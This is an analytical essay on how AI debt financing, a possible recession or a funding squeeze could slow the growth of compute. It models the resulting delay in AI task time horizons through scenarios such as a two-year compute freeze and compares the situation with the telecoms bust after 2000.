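Like OpenAI, other companies depend on outside funding for their plans. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest about $730 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* cites a Wells Fargo estimate that bonds funded around a third of AI investment in 2026, a larger share than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. A recession or a loss of investor confidence could therefore leave AI developers with far fewer chips than they plan, though the shortfall might take years to appear.

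### How a downturn reaches a training run

Companies borrow at the government bond rate plus a margin for risk, and both rose in 2026. Yields on long-term US government bonds reached levels last seen in 2002, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Mint reports that the average margin for financially strong companies rose from 0.74 to 0.95 percentage points in a year. On $100 billion of debt, that increase adds $210 million a year in interest, which a company like Microsoft can easily afford. Riskier AI borrowers paid a margin of nearly 3.5 percentage points.

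A company is worse off when lenders have no more to lend. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) mentions a large European bank that was nearing its limit on lending to the technology sector. Worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh, *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, 2026). But monthly totals vary widely. In the last week of October alone, SpaceX and Microsoft together raised $65 billion in debt (Ma, *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*, 2026).

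Companies can sell shares instead. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion this way, and a committee of its board thought it prudent to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". The rating agency S&P expects Meta to spend $132 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2028, so it will need outside money even if its business does well.

A recession would also reduce revenue. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its own costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slow growth could lead it to default on financing agreements. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. In the short run, however, fixed contracts could protect research.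 If customers use less, the company still has to pay for the chips, so it may as well run experiments on them unless it can rent them out.

The effect on future chips is slower and probably larger. *Once Upon A Time, AI's Circular Finance Was Called Fraud* (Whalen, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that backs OpenAI, cancelled orders for gas turbines that would have powered data centres and took a $3.7 billion write-down. The cancellation did not immediately reduce the number of chips AI developers had, but they would have fewer than otherwise from the time those data centres were due to open, if SoftBank would have built them.

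AI investment is now so large that a sharp cut could itself cause a recession. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that AI investment accounted for 1.39 percentage points of the US economy's 2.1% growth in the year to September 2026. The true contribution may be smaller, because the United States imports much of the equipment.

A fall in share prices would add to the damage by reducing household spending. The Economic Policy Institute calculates in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* that if US share prices fell by a quarter, households would lose about $10 trillion. People typically spend about 2 cents less for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. The institute saw little danger to the financial system, but its data end in 2025, when technology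 companies were still paying for most of their investment out of profits. Schmedders (2026) is much more worried about the financial system in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, written after a year of heavy borrowing by these companies.

### Longer projects as clusters grow

Even without a recession, Epoch AI expects growth in compute to slow because larger projects take longer. It estimated in 2025 how long a company has to wait between planning an investment and using the result:

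| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Expanding a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

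Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so the wait for the last project grows by less than two years. The rest of the five-year delay comes from assuming that investors proceed in stages and look at the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Suppose each stage multiplies compute by 2.2, and the first takes a year and each later one takes about four months longer than the one before. Over about five stages, the extra months add up to nearly five years.

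Epoch AI also mentions eight months per tenfold increase, and considers four months plausible. By the same calculation, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2034 at eight months, or 2032 at four. Some projects are also much faster than the table suggests. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

During the boom, investors waited less for evidence of returns than Epoch AI assumed. OpenAI signed large computing contracts before anyone knew whether spending by its customers would cover them. Epoch AI's assumption fits a funding squeeze better, because lenders then want to see revenue first. Companies that resume building after a squeeze also face the waiting times again. If companies cancel large data centres in 2027, the missing chips will matter mainly from 2028 to 2030, and a company that changes its mind in 2029 may not have the replacement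 until 2031 or later.

Epoch AI thinks frontier training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years despite the slowdown if companies gave final training runs a larger share of their compute. Most developers use only a small part of their compute for these runs. Giving them more would leave less for experiments or customers.

### From compute growth to task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon to estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

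Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ (lambda) is how much extra experiments help. It has no term for researchers because the model assumes that experiments are the bottleneck.

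The result follows in three steps:

1. The time horizon grows at ε × (growth of C + growth of A), where ε (epsilon) is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so A eventually grows λ ÷ β times as fast as E.
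3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, C and E grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows at ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) times that rate.

Both the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

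Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. The multiplier is therefore 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. For the time horizon to double every seven months, compute has to grow about 3.8-fold a year. Half that growth rate, measured logarithmically, is about twofold a year, and the time horizon would then double every 14 months.

If the model includes human researchers and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A recession would probably also slow hiring, which would bring the figure closer to 50%.

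### Evidence from Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line for models trained with the same algorithm. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR normally does, and otherwise converted scores on other tests into time horizons.

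They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points but let each combination of model family and test have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for their size. When they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, R-squared rose to 0.949.

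The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive because it covers only two model families and some of the flattening remains. It also tests only the first equation. In their model, almost half of the growth in time horizon comes from better algorithms, and comparing models that use the same algorithm can't show whether better algorithms depend on experiment compute.

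### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep growing at its historical rate, and that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue.

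On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half of the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so by 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because models reach 80% later than 50% and more of the remaining progress therefore falls in the slow period. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

The delays are longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real. With a flattening curve instead of a straight line, models reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

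Even an 80% success rate may be too low for many uses. METR (2026) warns that a 50% time horizon doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length, and that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If a slowdown delays higher reliability for longer, businesses could face a longer wait than the usual 50% figures suggest.

### What has happened since

The time horizon has grown much faster than the model's seven-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in January 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months in June. Some of the difference comes from how METR fits its curves. A correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered the time horizons estimated for recent models by up to 20%, far too little to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

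If growth in compute caused the acceleration, compute growth must have sped up as well. By the formula above, doubling every four months requires compute to grow more than 10x a year, and doubling every 89 days requires about 25x. OpenAI's stock of chips grew by only about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. That stock includes chips for serving customers, but it's hard to see how research compute could have grown nearly that fast, so something other than total compute must have changed.

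One possible explanation is reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were quickly raising the compute spent on it towards the level of pretraining, which they could do only once. If so, progress would arrive less than a year earlier than the old trend implied, and growth would then slow again. The fast growth reported in mid-2026 makes this explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out. Either way, the model can miss a large improvement that comes from using the same compute differently, and a developer short of money would have a strong reason to look for one.

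OpenAI has also raised its projected compute spending since the forecast, from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If spending is 43% higher in every year, OpenAI reaches each level of compute only about three months earlier at the old growth rate, or about ten months earlier if compute is growing 1.5-fold a year.

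The assumption most likely to fail is that AI agents doing research can't replace experiments. It rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, so the model can't be used to judge whether one would make a funding squeeze irrelevant. In the version with human labour, if compute were frozen, the research workforce would need to grow about 60-fold a year for the time horizon to keep doubling every seven months. No company can hire that fast. AI agents might multiply that fast for a while, but they would have to run on the same frozen stock of chips.

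### A two-year freeze

Suppose a company's R&D compute stops growing for two years and then returns to 3.8-fold growth. Under the simple rule, the time horizon also stops growing for two years, and every later milestone arrives two years late. Without the freeze, the time horizon would have grown almost 11-fold in those two years.

The simple rule is too pessimistic about the freeze itself, because it holds only when growth has been steady for some time. Researchers whose compute has stopped growing can still run as many experiments as before, and some of those will succeed. In the second equation, with E constant, efficiency after t years is

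A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate of algorithms just before the freeze, about 1.27 a year, or 3.6-fold. The answer depends on λ as well as on its ratio to β. Taking λ as 1 makes β about 1.05 and fits the researchers' statement that algorithms adjust to a new growth rate within months. Efficiency then improves 3.4-fold during the freeze instead of 13-fold, and the time horizon grows by 75%.

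| Scenario | Growth in time horizon over two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 10.8x | None |
| Freeze, simple rule | None | 2 years |
| Freeze, algorithms still improving | 1.75x | 1.5 years at first, later 2 |
| Freeze, simple rule plus staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 1.3x | 1.8 years |
| Flat spending, with each dollar buying 1.4 times as much compute each year | 1.8x | 1.5 years |

In the third scenario, the delay grows even after the freeze ends. By then, researchers have already made the discoveries that were easiest with their old computers, so the new chips at first bring less progress than usual. The delay is about 1.8 years one year after growth resumes, and it then approaches two years.

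If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, the company would miss a 64-fold increase instead of an 11-fold one, but the delay under the simple rule would still be two years. The delay could be longer in practice, because the calculation assumes that the company can return to its old growth rate immediately. That is unlikely for a company that has cancelled its data centres, given Epoch AI's waiting times.

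A complete freeze in compute would also be drastic, because a company would have to buy almost no chips beyond replacements. If its stock of chips has been growing 3.8-fold a year, it bought 74% of them in the past year. Buying the same number in each of the next two years would increase the stock 2.5-fold, and buying half as many would increase it by 74%, ignoring chips that wear out. By the simple rule, a recession that only stops investment from growing for two years would cause a delay of about 1.3 years.

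### Whether research would be the first thing to go

The pessimistic view is that investors will insist on profits. *Finance and AI Timelines*, written in response to the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that a bear market would push AI companies away from research and towards products such as customer service bots. It says a superhuman AI researcher is a bad investment in such a market because it makes no money until it leads to AGI. Someone replied that OpenAI was already doing what it could to raise revenue, so the main way to improve its profits would be to slash R&D.

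The argument about products has become much less convincing because coding agents are now one of the industry's best businesses, and much of what makes them useful to customers also makes them useful for AI research. A company that cares only about next year's revenue would still pay to improve them. It might well give up very large pretraining runs and other projects that take longer to pay off.

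The optimistic view is that a funding squeeze would make existing chips cheaper to rent, because a bankrupt cloud company's creditors would rather rent them out at a discount than switch them off. According to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), SpaceX cut Blackwell rents by as much as 35% in November. At that discount, the same budget rents 54% more compute, which is about four months of growth at the old rate. This gain would come only once, and only to companies that still have money and aren't locked into long contracts at the old price.

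Anthropic had $131 billion when it filed its prospectus, enough to pay for seven years of compute and infrastructure at the rate of early 2026, though its commitments are much larger than that. Alphabet's spending exceeded its cash income by $9 billion in the September quarter. It could close that gap by cutting its investment by less than a fifth, and would still buy chips on a very large scale. Amazon's gap was $35 billion, so it would have to cut far more.

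Falling share prices don't necessarily reduce investment either. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022 (Todd, 2024, *AI stocks could crash*), but the compute used for leading language models kept growing about fivefold a year. Todd guessed that a 50% fall in AI stocks might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, partly because a crash would be a sign that people expected less from AI. In a discussion on Todd's blog, one side argues that a burst bubble would slow progress in both compute and algorithms, and the other that large technology companies could keep investing because their main businesses don't depend much on the economic cycle. The second argument has become less reassuring since those companies began to borrow heavily.

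In the freeze calculation, algorithms keep improving, but only about a quarter as much as they would have with growing compute. The calculation leaves out any extra effort researchers might put into efficiency because compute is scarce, as some people expect them to. DeepSeek is the usual example of such effort, but its founder thought his company needed more compute than its foreign rivals for the same result.

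A bust in the United States could also change who builds the best models. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that it would favour China. A commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* expects the US and Chinese governments to pay for AI development if private money runs out, because neither would want to lose the race. *What happens if we have another AI winter* adds that OpenAI and DeepMind weren't founded to make chatbots, so a weak chatbot market wouldn't end their interest in AGI. That interest wouldn't fund data centres, but it does affect which projects the companies would cut last.

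### The telecoms bust after 2000

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies built far more network capacity than they could sell. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt with $107 billion in assets, a record at the time. The internet kept growing, and later companies could use fibre-optic cables that earlier investors had lost money on.

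AI investment is larger relative to US GDP than investment in the internet and telecoms boom was, though how much larger depends on what is counted. Parekh gives a peak of 1.1% of GDP for the internet and telecoms boom and 3.6% for AI, more than three times as much. Jefferies uses a broader category, all investment in software and information processing, which was 4.46% of GDP in December 2000 and about a fifth higher, at 5.35%, in September 2026.

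In Jefferies' numbers, the peak of 4.46% of GDP in December 2000, before the bust, was still the record when the AI boom began more than 20 years later. A similar pause in AI would last much longer than the two-year freeze above. But the share of GDP is a poor guide to compute. The economy grew and computers became vastly cheaper in those years, so people bought far more computing power in 2010 than in 2000 with a smaller share of their income.

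The Economic Policy Institute thinks the 2001 crash did less damage than the 2008 crash because dot-com companies had raised much of their money by selling shares, so shareholders took the losses when those companies failed. In 2008, unpaid mortgages brought down one lender after another. By that standard, the AI boom became more dangerous during 2026, as companies funded it with bonds and loans instead of profits.

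AI companies would also inherit less from a bust than internet companies did. A fibre-optic cable can carry traffic for decades, and newer equipment at each end makes it faster. AI chips wear out, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so a surplus of chips is worth much less after five years. The buildings and power connections last longer and take the longest to replace. A developer that bought an unfinished data centre cheaply in 2028 could skip much of the wait shown in Epoch AI's table.
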